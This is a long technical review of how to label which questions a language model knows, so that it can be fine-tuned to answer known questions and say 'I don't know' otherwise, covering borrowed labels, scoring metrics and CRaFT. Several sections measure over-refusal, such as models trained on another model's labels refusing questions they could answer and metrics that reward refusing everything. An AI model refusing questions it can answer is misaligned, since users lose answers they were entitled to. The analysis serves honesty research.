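Disagreement between annotators who write reference answers is not a reliable sign that the answer is disputed. Min and colleagues calculated that pairs of annotators gave identical answers to the Natural Questions test set only 49.2% of the time, and they attribute this largely to ambiguity. To identify a real dispute, a developer has to check whether good sources still conflict once the meaning, date and level of detail are fixed.

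Builders of test sets often remove disputed questions. Vu and colleagues dropped controversial ones, and Haas and colleagues removed questions on which sources conflicted when they built SimpleQA Verified. This makes grading easier, but a training set built the same way contains no examples of how to report a dispute. If the disputed question is when Genghis Khan was born, a developer can ask the model "Which birth years have historians proposed for Genghis Khan?" The answer to this can be checked, and the model's responses show whether the target for the original question should be "I don't know" or an account of the disagreement.

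### Using a larger model to recognize ignorance

Checking sources by hand is slow, so an automatic way to tell a fact the model lacks from a question with no single answer would help. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried this on ordinary text in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. The next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is almost certainly "Sweden", so a model that is uncertain there lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, and no amount of further training would remove the uncertainty.

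The researchers used a larger model to classify a smaller model's uncertainty. They picked out words that LLaMA 7B was unsure about in new Wikipedia articles and ran the same text through LLaMA 30B or 65B. If the larger model was nearly certain, they treated the small model's uncertainty as ignorance. If it was about as uncertain as the small one, they treated the uncertainty as inherent in the text.

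They then trained a linear probe on the small model's activations to predict these labels without access to the larger model. Its AUC was 0.94 with labels from the 30-billion-parameter model and 0.93 with labels from the 65-billion-parameter one, while the small model's own entropy predicted the labels barely better than chance. The probe also worked on computer code, parliamentary debates and technical forums, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.88. But the task was artificially easy because the researchers had left out cases where the larger model was only slightly uncertain. When they included those cases, accuracy for the 65-billion-parameter pairing fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

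They also tested a method that needs no training. It shows the small model a text followed by one of the model's own guesses for the next word, then repeats the text as a new document. The model should tend to copy the guess if it lacks a fact, and be less influenced by it if it has learned that many continuations are reasonable. The method had an AUC of about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B but was close to chance for the Pythia models.

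The method assumes that the larger model knows whatever there is to know, which is its weak point. If neither model knows an obscure fact, both are uncertain, and the method classifies the fact as inherently uncertain. Users most need to hear "I don't know" in those cases. Conversely, if the larger model has memorized a passage, it will be certain of words that nobody could have predicted from the context. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They tried to build a test with independent labels from Wikidata, a public database of facts, but could not get the models to respond to the prompts as intended.

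The problem has shrunk since then as larger models have improved, but even the best still lack many facts. A developer could use the method to sort questions on which a small model's responses vary. If a strong model answers a question consistently, the small model probably lacks the fact, and "I don't know" is a reasonable target once someone has checked that the strong model is right. If the strong model's responses vary too, the question may be ambiguous, disputed or obscure, and a person has to review it before labeling it.

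## Labels that reflect another model's or a person's knowledge

Sampling responses from every new model is expensive, so a developer may want to reuse another model's labels or have people write the answers and refusals. The training data then reflect what that model or those people know, rather than what the new model knows. Several researchers have argued that training a model to imitate such data can make it dishonest, even if every statement in the data is true.

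### The imitation argument

Supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers is a form of behaviour cloning, which means training a model to reproduce what a demonstrator did. Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, pointed out that the demonstrator may know more than the model. Let *x* be a response and *h* something the demonstrator knew. A model that lacks *h* imitates best if it gives each response with probability

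*P*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*x* | *h*) · *P*(*h*), summed over everything *h* could be

This amounts to guessing *h* and then responding as if the guess were knowledge. Suppose a geographer writes the training answers and always states capitals without hedging. A model that considers Bamako 70% likely to be the capital of Burkina Faso and Ouagadougou 30% likely will answer "Bamako" 70% of the time and "Ouagadougou" the rest, also without hedging. It will never say "I don't know", because the geographer never did.

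The reverse happens when the model knows more than the demonstrator. If the geographer answers "I don't know" to a chemistry question that the model can answer, the model learns to withhold what it knows. Gao considers this less dangerous, although it makes a model look less capable than it is. One dataset can cause both problems in different subjects.

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made a similar argument in a 2023 talk, summarized by the technology news site The Decoder. He compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that turns the graph into answers. Training the model to name the genre of *Star Wars* teaches it to report what it knows, if the graph contains that fact. But if the graph lacks the title of the film about Han Solo, training on the answer "Solo" teaches the model to answer without knowing.

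Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated Schulman's argument and added that a model may memorize the new answer, which does little harm, but that generalizing from many such examples is harmful. Goldberg and Schulman both worried about small open models trained on ChatGPT's output, a popular shortcut at the time. Such a model would learn to make up facts from being trained on answers that ChatGPT knew and it did not. It might also decline questions that it could answer but ChatGPT could not.

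The argument in Goldberg's essay is about questions a model answers from memory. A reader objected that training on human demonstrations had reduced hallucination in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, but that result came from tasks such as summarizing, where the model should use only the text it is given.

Goldberg concluded that supervised training could not avoid the problem, because nobody knows what the model knows. Knowledge labels weaken that premise if they describe the model being trained. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that when a model was trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", it gave that response more often as test questions became less familiar.

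### Training Llama on other models' labels

To test labels taken from another model, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on labels from its own responses and, separately, on labels from two other models of about the same size, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat. The table shows how each version responded to the TriviaQA test questions, in percent. The last column is the sum of correct answers and justified refusals.

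| Source of the labels | Correct answers | Justified refusals | Refusals of known questions | Wrong answers | Correct or justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama itself | 28.57 | 46.19 | 19.24 | 6.00 | 74.75 |
| Mistral | 18.35 | 50.65 | 27.68 | 3.31 | 69.00 |
| Baichuan | 8.85 | 53.07 | 36.37 | 1.71 | 61.92 |

With Baichuan's labels, the model lost more than two thirds of its correct answers, but it also gave fewer wrong ones. This supports the imitation argument's claim that labels from another model teach a model to withhold what it knows, but not its claim that they teach it to make things up.

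Cheng and colleagues conclude that labels have to come from the model being trained. They also say that the borrowed datasets contained many "unknown" labels, and that these made the model more likely to refuse. That undermines their conclusion, because a dataset of Llama's own labels with as many refusals might have done similar damage.

A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that extra refusals alone could explain the whole loss from using another model's labels. The model answered 34.6% of the questions after training on its own labels and 21.7% after training on Mistral's. Suppose the first version had also refused a random selection of the questions it answered, until it too answered only 21.7%. Its combined share of correct answers and justified refusals would have dropped to about 67.4%, slightly below the 69.0% that Mistral's labels gave. The same calculation for Baichuan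 gives 61.0%, against an actual 61.9%. However, a model trained on stricter labels of its own would probably refuse mostly doubtful questions rather than random ones, and so lose less.

A fair test would give every dataset the same questions, the same answers and the same proportion of "unknown" labels. Cheng and colleagues normally use the labelling model's own correct responses as targets, so the borrowed datasets probably changed the wording of the answers too. To test whether borrowed labels cause guessing, the researchers would need a teacher that knows much more than the student.

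### How often two models need different labels

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. If a developer labelled each question from a single attempt by one of these models and reused the labels for another, about one in five labels would be wrong. Some of those mismatches are due to chance, since the same model can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

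Other differences in labels may reflect a difference in overall ability. Suppose two models rank questions in the same order of difficulty, but one knows the easiest 70% and the other only the easiest 50%. They need different labels for 20% of the questions, yet the developer could correct all of these labels by moving a single difficulty cutoff.

Models do seem to agree closely on which subjects are hard. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared twelve model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They estimated how much of the variation in a model's results is specific to that model:

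model-specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's results and the average of other models' results, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. For accuracy by subject, the share was only about 0.04. The average of the other models' results correlated at 0.83 with a model's accuracy by subject, compared with 0.43 for the model's own predictions after it had read the exact questions. Results on individual questions within a subject may vary more from model to model.

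If knowledge labels mostly track general difficulty, a model trained on them mostly learns which questions are hard for language models. It would avoid many errors, but it would still refuse to answer questions about obscure facts it knows and guess when it doesn't know a common one. Labelling would also take less work, because a developer could rank questions once by how many models answer them correctly, then grade a small sample of a new model's answers to decide where in the ranking "unknown" should begin.

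### Whether a model can tell what it knows

Labels specific to one model are worth making only if that model has some internal sign of its own knowledge that it can learn to use through training. Researchers test this by comparing how well a model predicts its own success with how well another model predicts the first model's success.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, fine-tuned models to estimate whether answers were correct. On questions from MMLU, Mistral 7B judged the correctness of Llama 2 7B's answers more accurately than Llama 2 7B did. To test whether the models had learned only which questions are difficult, the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, which left the question as the only useful clue. Models trained this way estimated correctness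 about as well as a probe, but much worse than models trained on the real answers. Question difficulty is therefore a large part, but not all, of what these estimators learn.

Knowing the right answer helps in judging someone else's, so a well-informed model can win this comparison even if the other model has good self-knowledge. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, removed that advantage by training Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would get it right. Their accuracies were 77.6% and 78.2%, respectively. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate, and the similar scores are only weak evidence that models lack self-knowledge.

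Ashuach and colleagues designed a better test, training probes on one model's activations to predict whether another model would answer correctly. On the full sets of factual questions, these probes did about as well as probes of the model itself in two of three cases. The researchers suspected that agreement between models was hiding a difference, because a sign that Gemma will answer correctly is usually a sign that Llama will too. On questions where the two models' results differed, a model's own probe did better, raising the AUC on TriviaQA by 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. It had no such advantage in mathematics.

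The advantage is real but of little practical use. The reported percentages imply that a model's own probe had an AUC of only about 0.49 to 0.57 on these TriviaQA questions, which is close to guessing. The probes therefore got very little information from the activations on the questions where borrowed labels would be wrong. A model trained on its own labels may have difficulty learning the part of those labels that is specific to it.

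Kadavath and colleagues had found a similarly small effect in 2022. They trained two models of roughly equal ability on different text and compared them on TriviaQA questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right. They then trained each model to predict which questions it would answer correctly, and separately which ones the other model would. Model B predicted its own correct answers better than model A predicted B's, with an AUC of 0.872 against 0.846, but both models predicted A's equally well.

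Outside factual recall, the evidence is mixed. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, report that models predicted properties of their own responses, such as the second character, better than other models did, although GPT-3.5 was an exception on the tasks used in training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its behaviour were more useful for predicting that behaviour than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Blandfort and Pawar, however, found that models' predictions about themselves were hardly more accurate for their own behaviour than for other models' behaviour. These tasks are also quite different from detecting that the model lacks a fact.

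None of this justifies copying another model's labels. Mistral could judge Llama's answers because Kapoor and colleagues had trained it on graded answers and then showed it what Llama had said. Xiao and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the graded answers of eight models. On average, its predictions were 2.2 percentage points more accurate than those of eight predictors each trained on one model's answers. A developer could use such a predictor to estimate what a new model knows and label questions for it, whereas copied labels describe what the old model knew.

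### Questions that nobody can answer

People can also supply labels by deciding which questions have no known answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced the SelfAware dataset for this purpose and tested 20 models, including GPT-3 and LLaMA. The models were considerably worse than people at recognizing the limits of their knowledge. A later dataset, HoneSet, has 930 questions written by experts and expanded with GPT-4's help.

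Kusuma and colleagues point out that such datasets leave out simple facts that a particular model never learned. Their examples of unanswerable questions include "Who will win the 2028 United States presidential election?" and "What is the name of Singapore's biggest volcano?" The labels are the same for every current model, so developers can safely share them. But a model trained on them learns to recognize kinds of questions, such as those about the future or those with a false premise. A small model that never learned the capital of Burkina Faso can't tell that it lacks the answer from the wording of the question.

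An experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests how different the two tasks are. They prompted Llama-2-7b-chat to say when it did not know an answer, and gave it 8,857 questions about invented entities from the ALCUNA dataset. It declined 92% of them without any honesty training. With the same prompt, it declined only 54% of the TriviaQA questions labelled unknown. The strict labels explain some of the gap, because the model could sometimes answer those questions. A developer who tested only on invented entities might conclude that the model hardly needed honesty training.

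Learning may carry over better from ordinary questions to unanswerable ones. After Kapoor and colleagues trained models on graded answers to ordinary questions, the models gave SelfAware's unanswerable questions lower confidence than models without this training did. It still makes sense to include some unanswerable questions in the training data, with suitable targets. For example, the right response to the volcano question is that Singapore has no volcanoes, and the election question will need a new label after November 2028.

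### When borrowed labels are good enough

Borrowing labels makes most sense between versions of a model that share their pretraining, such as a chat model before and after a small update. Similar size and ability are not enough. Kadavath and colleagues' two models had the same architecture, but there were 1,476 TriviaQA test questions that one got right and the other got wrong.

If a much stronger model fails a question on every attempt, a weaker model will usually fail too, so the stronger model's "unknown" labels are fairly safe to reuse for the weaker one. Its "known" labels are riskier. When a developer reuses a weak model's labels for a stronger model, the "unknown" labels are the riskier ones. Recent events are an exception to both rules, because a weaker model with newer training data may know facts that a stronger one lacks.

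Before reusing a dataset, a developer can relabel a random sample for the new model. If 20 of 400 labels change, about 5% of the whole set is probably wrong for that model, with a standard error of about one percentage point. Relabeling the sample takes only 4,000 responses, at ten per question. The developer should count false "known" and false "unknown" labels separately, and label the sample twice to see how many changes are due to chance.

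The target answers for known questions should come from the new model anyway. If the new model gives no correct answer in several attempts, the developer can drop the question, which removes many false "known" labels with little extra work. False "unknown" labels are easier to miss because their target is a fixed refusal, which doesn't have to be sampled from the new model. The developer will find them only by asking the new model those questions too.

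## How the labels are tested

Nobody has an independent record of what a language model knows, so a developer who labels the capital of Burkina Faso as unknown to a model can't check that label directly. Researchers therefore usually test labels indirectly, by training a model on them and seeing whether it then answers the questions it knows and abstains on the rest. This test requires labels for the test questions too, which researchers usually make with the same rule and the same original model.

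If the same rule labels the training and test sets, a systematic mistake in it affects both. For example, the grading program might reject unusual spellings of foreign names, such as "Wagadugu". The model would then learn to decline questions about foreign places, and the test would count those refusals as justified because it contains the same false labels. A developer who fixed the grader could train a better model and still get a lower score on the old test.

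### What a model scores by refusing everything

Cheng and colleagues judge their models mainly by the combined share of correct answers and justified refusals, which they call the "truthful rate". A simple way to examine such a measure is to work out what a model would score if it refused every question. It would get no credit for correct answers but full credit for every question labelled unknown, so its truthful rate would equal the share of "unknown" labels:

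| Test set | Always refusing | Prompt only | Supervised fine-tuning | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 54.95% | 66.93% | 74.75% | 78.96% |
| Natural Questions | 75.35% | 61.47% | 69.92% | 72.30% |

On TriviaQA, the trained models have a clearly higher truthful rate than a model that never answers. The best result came from sampling ten responses and having a second trained model choose among them. On Natural Questions, none of the six methods, including prompting, beats the model that never answers. The best of them answered 15.40% of the questions correctly, which is more useful to a user than no answers, but the truthful rate gives a refusal the same credit as an answer.

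If the model's responses stay the same, raising the known threshold can increase this score but cannot lower it. Suppose the original model answered a question correctly in eight of ten attempts and the trained model refuses it. The refusal counts as a mistake at a threshold of 0.5 but as justified at 1.0. Correct answers count toward the score at any threshold. If the labels marked every question as unknown, the fine-tuned model in the TriviaQA row would have a truthful rate of 94%, because it answered 6% of the questions incorrectly.

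### Other scores and their flaws

Yang and colleagues' honesty score handles this case better. It is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness, so a model that always refuses scores only 0.5, the same as one that never refuses or refuses at random.

The reliability score that An and colleagues used for GeoDe combines two F1 scores, one for answering known questions and one for abstaining on unknown ones. A model that always refuses gets an F1 of zero for answering, and so a reliability of zero. The abstention F1 is misleading by itself. Llama 3 8B got only 6.8% of the SimpleQA questions right before training, so a model that refused all of them would have an abstention F1 of 96.5, higher than the 96.1 of the best trained model.

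Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, the paper that introduced CRaFT, proposed a Truthful Helpfulness Score that needs no knowledge labels for the test questions. They define it by the areas of triangles on a graph, but it simplifies to

score = *C* − *W* · (*C*₀/*W*₀)

where *C* and *W* are the shares of right and wrong answers after training, and *C*₀ and *W*₀ are the same shares before it. Always refusing scores 0, and so does leaving the model unchanged.

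This is the payoff rule with a penalty of *C*₀/*W*₀ for each wrong answer, so the penalty depends on how good the original model was. The penalty is 0.4 points for Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions and 4.1 for Llama 3 8B on a set of science questions. There is no reason to think that errors on the science questions do ten times as much harm as errors on Natural Questions.

Zhu and colleagues also invented an example that exposes a flaw in the older scores. An original model gets 50 of 100 questions right. After one kind of training, model A gets 30 right and 20 wrong and refuses 50. After another, model B gets 30 right and 15 wrong and refuses 55. B is plainly better, since it gives as many right answers and fewer wrong ones. The table adds three simple policies for comparison, and counts a question as known if the original model got it right:

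| Trained model | Truthful rate | Honesty score | Reliability | Truthful Helpfulness Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Never refuses (unchanged) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses half at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

(Zhu and colleagues print truthful rates of 0.80 and 0.75 for A and B, but both are 0.70 by Cheng and colleagues' definition.)

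A scores higher than B on honesty and reliability because these scores leave out five questions that the original model got wrong and B gets right. Yang and colleagues deliberately set such questions aside. An and colleagues and *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) each sort responses into a table that has no cell for them, so the reliability figures above omit them too. B gets no credit for its five new correct answers but still loses credit for refusing five more of the questions that the original model got right. The more a model's abilities change during training, the less these scores can be trusted.

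### Asking again in a different way

A developer can make the test labels with a different prompt, grader or number of responses than the training labels, so that the model isn't marked correct for reproducing mistakes found only in the training labels. The developer can also test the trained model's refusals directly by asking the refused questions again and insisting on an answer.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the Refusal Index as the rank correlation between how likely a model is to refuse a question and how likely it is to get that question wrong. An index of 1 means that the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means that its likelihood of refusing does not tend to rise or fall with its chance of error.

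Each question shows only whether the model refused and whether its answer, free or forced, was wrong. The researchers therefore assume that two hidden scores lie behind these outcomes, one for the tendency to refuse and one for difficulty, and that the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. They find the ρ that best fits the counts and convert it:

Refusal Index = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2)

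Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions. It gets 40 of those wrong when forced to answer, and 10 of the other 50 wrong. Then ρ is 0.81 and the index is 0.80. A model that refuses everything has no index, because there are no answered questions to compare with the refused ones.

The index changes little when a model merely becomes more cautious. Pan and colleagues gave models four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. For the five models they report in detail, the index typically varied by 9% of its average, compared with 22% for a common F-score. This stability is useful for comparing labels, since some labelling rules produce far more refusals than others. But they compared 16 existing models, not labelling methods, and the index could overrate a model fine-tuned to refuse. If a model still refuses when told to answer, they count the response as wrong, which makes the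 original refusal look justified.

### Using training and training data as evidence

Another check is whether the model still fails "unknown" questions after training on other facts. SliCK's labels passed, because the model never answered more than 3.2% of those questions correctly. Labels based on P(True) did worse in a preliminary comparison. This is one way to compare labelling methods without relying on the labels themselves.

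When the pretraining data is public, searching it is a better check on "known" labels than on "unknown" ones. If a fact is missing from the data, a "known" label probably reflects a lucky guess. But an "unknown" label can be correct even if the fact is in the data.

For other models, a developer can write questions about events that happened after the training data end. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 300 questions about features of the video game Minecraft that its wiki documented only after March 2025. To check that models had not seen these pages, they asked the questions without supplying any documents. GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data end in June 2024, scored highest, at 19.8%, apparently by guessing from older rules of the game. So a model may answer some questions correctly even when it cannot have read the facts.

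The abstention rate on these questions also depends heavily on what counts as an abstention. Asked about copper horse armor, a recent addition, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore give no protection. Thakur and colleagues do not count this as admitting ignorance. When models had no documents, 32.4% of responses to the new questions contained this kind of denial, so a grader that accepted such denials as abstentions would have reported a far higher rate. The study compares models, not ways of labelling training data.

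Yang and colleagues did use questions of this kind to compare training methods. Besides their 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, they tested 1,000 easy questions that the original model had written itself and answered correctly. The honesty score can be recalculated with prudence from the first set and over-conservativeness from the second:

| Method | New papers declined | Easy questions declined | Recalculated honesty score | Honesty score on TriviaQA |
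|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 28.9% | 1.5% | 63.7 | 60.6 |
| ABSOLUTE | 34.2% | 8.0% | 63.1 | 68.9 |
| CONFIDENCE (percentage) | 87.3% | 5.1% | 91.1 | 74.4 |
| CONFIDENCE (words) | 79.9% | 3.6% | 88.2 | 74.1 |
| MULTISAMPLE | 86.2% | 9.4% | 88.4 | 75.9 |

Keeping the sampled accuracy in the training data still has a clear advantage in this test, but MULTISAMPLE's lead over CONFIDENCE does not hold up, and plain known-or-unknown labels do no better than a prompt. These questions are either very easy or impossible, though, so they provide little evidence about whether the labels are right near the knowledge boundary, where most of the doubtful labels are.

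Some other tests contain only unanswerable questions and report how many the model declines, so a model that always refused would score 100%. Becker and colleagues avoided this by testing equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Their method recognized more of the unanswerable ones than the other methods did, but it also refused most often in their other tests, so interpreting that result requires knowing how many answerable questions it declined.

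### Equal refusal rates and stated penalties

If one set of labels makes a model refuse more often than another, the model will usually give fewer wrong answers even if the labels are no more accurate. To compare the labels fairly, researchers can adjust the models until they refuse equally often and then count their right answers, or set a penalty for wrong answers in advance and compare total scores.

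Both checks need only the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals. An and colleagues published enough to calculate these for a test in which each prompt contained a passage with the answer and related passages without it. The last two columns give points per 100 questions, with one point for a right answer and a penalty of one or three for a wrong one:

| Source of the labels | Right | Wrong | Refused | Reliability | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
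|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One graded answer (R-Tuning) | 50.4% | 15.3% | 34.3% | 62.1 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| Question-only probe, random questions | 63.3% | 16.8% | 19.9% | 60.8 | 46.5 | 12.9 |
| Question-only probe (GeoDe) | 49.1% | 11.4% | 39.5% | 64.5 | 37.7 | 14.9 |
| Question-and-answer probe, random questions | 50.0% | 15.7% | 34.3% | 63.5 | 34.3 | 2.9 |
| Question-and-answer probe (GeoDe) | 53.4% | 13.0% | 33.6% | 65.7 | 40.4 | 14.4 |

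Three of these models happen to refuse about a third of the questions. Among them, the question-and-answer version of GeoDe gives at least three points more right answers and over two points fewer wrong ones, so it passes the matched comparison. The question-only probe without GeoDe's selection has the lowest reliability of the five but earns the most points at a penalty of one, so a quiz app developer who relied on the reliability score would have chosen the wrong model. The probe's lead over both versions of GeoDe disappears at a penalty of three.

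This is a test of reading documents, and its results may not carry over to closed-book questions. For those, An and colleagues report only F1 scores, which are not enough to work out how often each model refused.

Zhu and colleagues report the shares of correct and wrong answers for closed-book questions. Their method, CRaFT, chooses training questions partly by how consistent the model's responses are and by how a short round of training changes its accuracy. On TriviaQA, with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, Llama 2 7B scores 25.6 points per 100 questions after CRaFT and 23.0 after training on labels based on correctness alone. Llama 3 8B's scores are nearly equal at that penalty, 32.6 and 32.2, but at a penalty of three it scores 10.8 with CRaFT and 5.8 with the correctness labels. On Natural Questions, all four trained models score below zero even at a penalty of one, so they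 would have scored higher by refusing every question.

The same calculation supports Cheng and colleagues' advice to use a model's own labels, but only up to a certain penalty. On TriviaQA, Llama scores higher when trained on its own labels than on Mistral's or Baichuan's for any penalty below about 3.8. Mistral's labels do better than Llama's above that penalty, and Baichuan's do better than Llama's above about 4.6, because training on the other models' labels makes Llama refuse more.

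None of these comparisons passes all the checks. The fine-tuning check supports SliCK's "unknown" labels but does not measure how well they teach a model to abstain. The evidence for GeoDe and CRaFT comes from trained models and does not show whether individual labels are right. Researchers could make these comparisons much easier to judge by publishing the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals for each model. Readers could then apply the penalty that suits their use.

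## How fine-tuning changes what the model can answer

A knowledge label usually describes a model before training, but users get the trained model. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Burkina Faso answers Ouagadougou in three of ten responses, and a developer with a threshold of 0.5 labels the question unknown. Training on other questions might make the right answer easier to produce, so that the model soon gives it seven times in ten. The target is still "I don't know", so the developer is now teaching the model to refuse a question it can answer. Training can also damage facts the model could recall before, which makes "known" labels wrong, and it may add a few new facts.

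### New facts at the expense of old ones

Gekhman and colleagues' study, which introduced SliCK's four categories, mainly examined how fine-tuning changes what a model can answer. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions, using the reference answers as targets, and varied the share of questions labelled Unknown. After 50 epochs (passes through the data), the model reproduced every target. They then tested it on questions about other people and places.

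The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. Up to then the unknown examples did no harm, since leaving them out gave almost the same accuracy. After that, accuracy fell as the model learned them. The researchers fitted a straight-line formula, in percent:

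test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned / all examples)

For a set of half known and half unknown examples, the formula predicts 36.4% accuracy once the model has learned them all. The measured accuracy was 38.8%, so the formula is only a rough guide. The coefficients were smaller, at +3.2 and −3.0, for types of question not in the training data. Learning where unfamiliar places are could therefore make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

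The damage was greatest when the training set contained only unknown facts. The table shows the share of test questions that the model then answered correctly:

| Test questions | Best epoch | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Unknown | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| All | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The test had 10,481 questions, so between the two points the model lost about 1,420 right answers in the top two categories and gained about 200 in the bottom two. The "Unknown" labels remained accurate, but the model now answered 44% of the HighlyKnown questions incorrectly. Gekhman and colleagues did not determine whether the model had lost these facts or failed to use them.

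Moderately known facts made the best training data. At the best epoch, training on MaybeKnown questions gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown questions. The difference came mostly from the MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% after MaybeKnown training and 60.1% after HighlyKnown training. A natural mixture of all four categories did about as well overall (43.5%), as long as training stopped early. So a model's accuracy on questions it sometimes gets right depends heavily on what else it trains on. The labels for these questions also depend most on the threshold.

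Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to the unknown half of a mixed training set with "I don't know". The model's accuracy on the questions it answered was 61.8% both at the best epoch and after 50 epochs, while the share of questions it answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%. The share of all questions it answered correctly, which is the product of these two figures, fell from 36.3% to 34.4%. With the original answers as targets, that share fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Replacing the answers therefore more than halved the drop from long training, but the model still gave fewer right answers than it did with the original targets.

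### What a model falls back on when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of why the targets for unknown questions have so much influence. If a model has no useful associations with a question, it has difficulty learning the specific answer, but it can still reduce its training error by learning what kind of response such questions get. That amounts to one "blind guess" for all of them:

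*P*(*y*) = the response distribution with the lowest total training error over the unfamiliar examples

The model then gives this response to other questions it finds unfamiliar. To test the idea, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For the first, the right answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, they were always B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

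They also tried three sets of targets for TriviaQA questions, and measured how unfamiliar each question was by counting the wrong answers among 12 responses:

- With the correct answer as the target for every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions, it abstained more and more.
- With the same number of "I don't know" targets on randomly chosen questions, it abstained about equally often whether or not it knew the answer.

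When an "unknown" label is outdated, the training data pairs a refusal with a question that the model can now answer. Enough of these labels would make the second dataset resemble the third, and the model would presumably get worse at telling when to abstain.

The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning. When a right answer scored 2 points and both a wrong answer and an abstention scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When an abstention scored 0 instead, the model abstained on them, which gives a higher expected score whenever its chance of being right is below 60%.

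Models trained as graders also make blind guesses about unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to score the facts in long responses, then used the scores as rewards to train another copy of the model. A grader trained on responses from GPT-3.5, which included true statements that Llama could not verify, scored unfamiliar claims far too high. A grader trained on Llama's own responses did not, because most of the unfamiliar claims in those responses were false. When the second grader supplied the rewards, 64% of the facts in the model's biographies were true, compared with 53% with the first grader. For film and book plots, the figures were 80% and 54%.

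### CRaFT and its two conflicts

Zhu and colleagues designed their method, CRaFT, around two ways in which knowledge labels can confuse a model during training. They call the first "static conflict". For example, a model correctly answers "Chicago" when asked which city O'Hare International Airport is in, but gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport, which is in Rockford. The model's activations for the two questions are almost the same, but the training target is an answer for the first and "I don't know" for the second. Although both labels are correct, the model may not be able to tell the questions apart and may start refusing both. To measure how common such conflicts are, the researchers found the most similar known question for each unknown one and counted the pairs above a similarity cutoff, such as 0.97.

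"Dynamic conflict" occurs when labels become outdated because the model's answers change during training. For example, a model is asked how many teams in the Scottish league have a name ending in "United". Before training it answers one, but the reference answer is three, so its training target is "I don't know". During training the model comes to answer three, but the target remains "I don't know".

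CRaFT tries to remove both conflicts before the main training begins:

1. Measure the model's accuracy and certainty on each question. For TriviaQA, accuracy is the share of ten responses that are right, and certainty is how similar the responses are to one another. For the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, accuracy is the probability the model gives to the right letter, and certainty is higher when the probability is concentrated on fewer letters.
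2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers almost perfectly. This is the rehearsal run.
3. Measure the copy's accuracy on every question.
4. Discard the questions that began below the accuracy threshold and rose during the rehearsal.
5. From the remaining questions, keep the known ones with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest.
6. Train the original model on these, with "I don't know" as the target for the unknown ones.

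The main text defines the change in accuracy as the copy's accuracy minus the original model's *certainty*. This must be a misprint, because an appendix defines the change as the difference between the two models' accuracies. Zhu and colleagues left the formula unchanged in the conference version.

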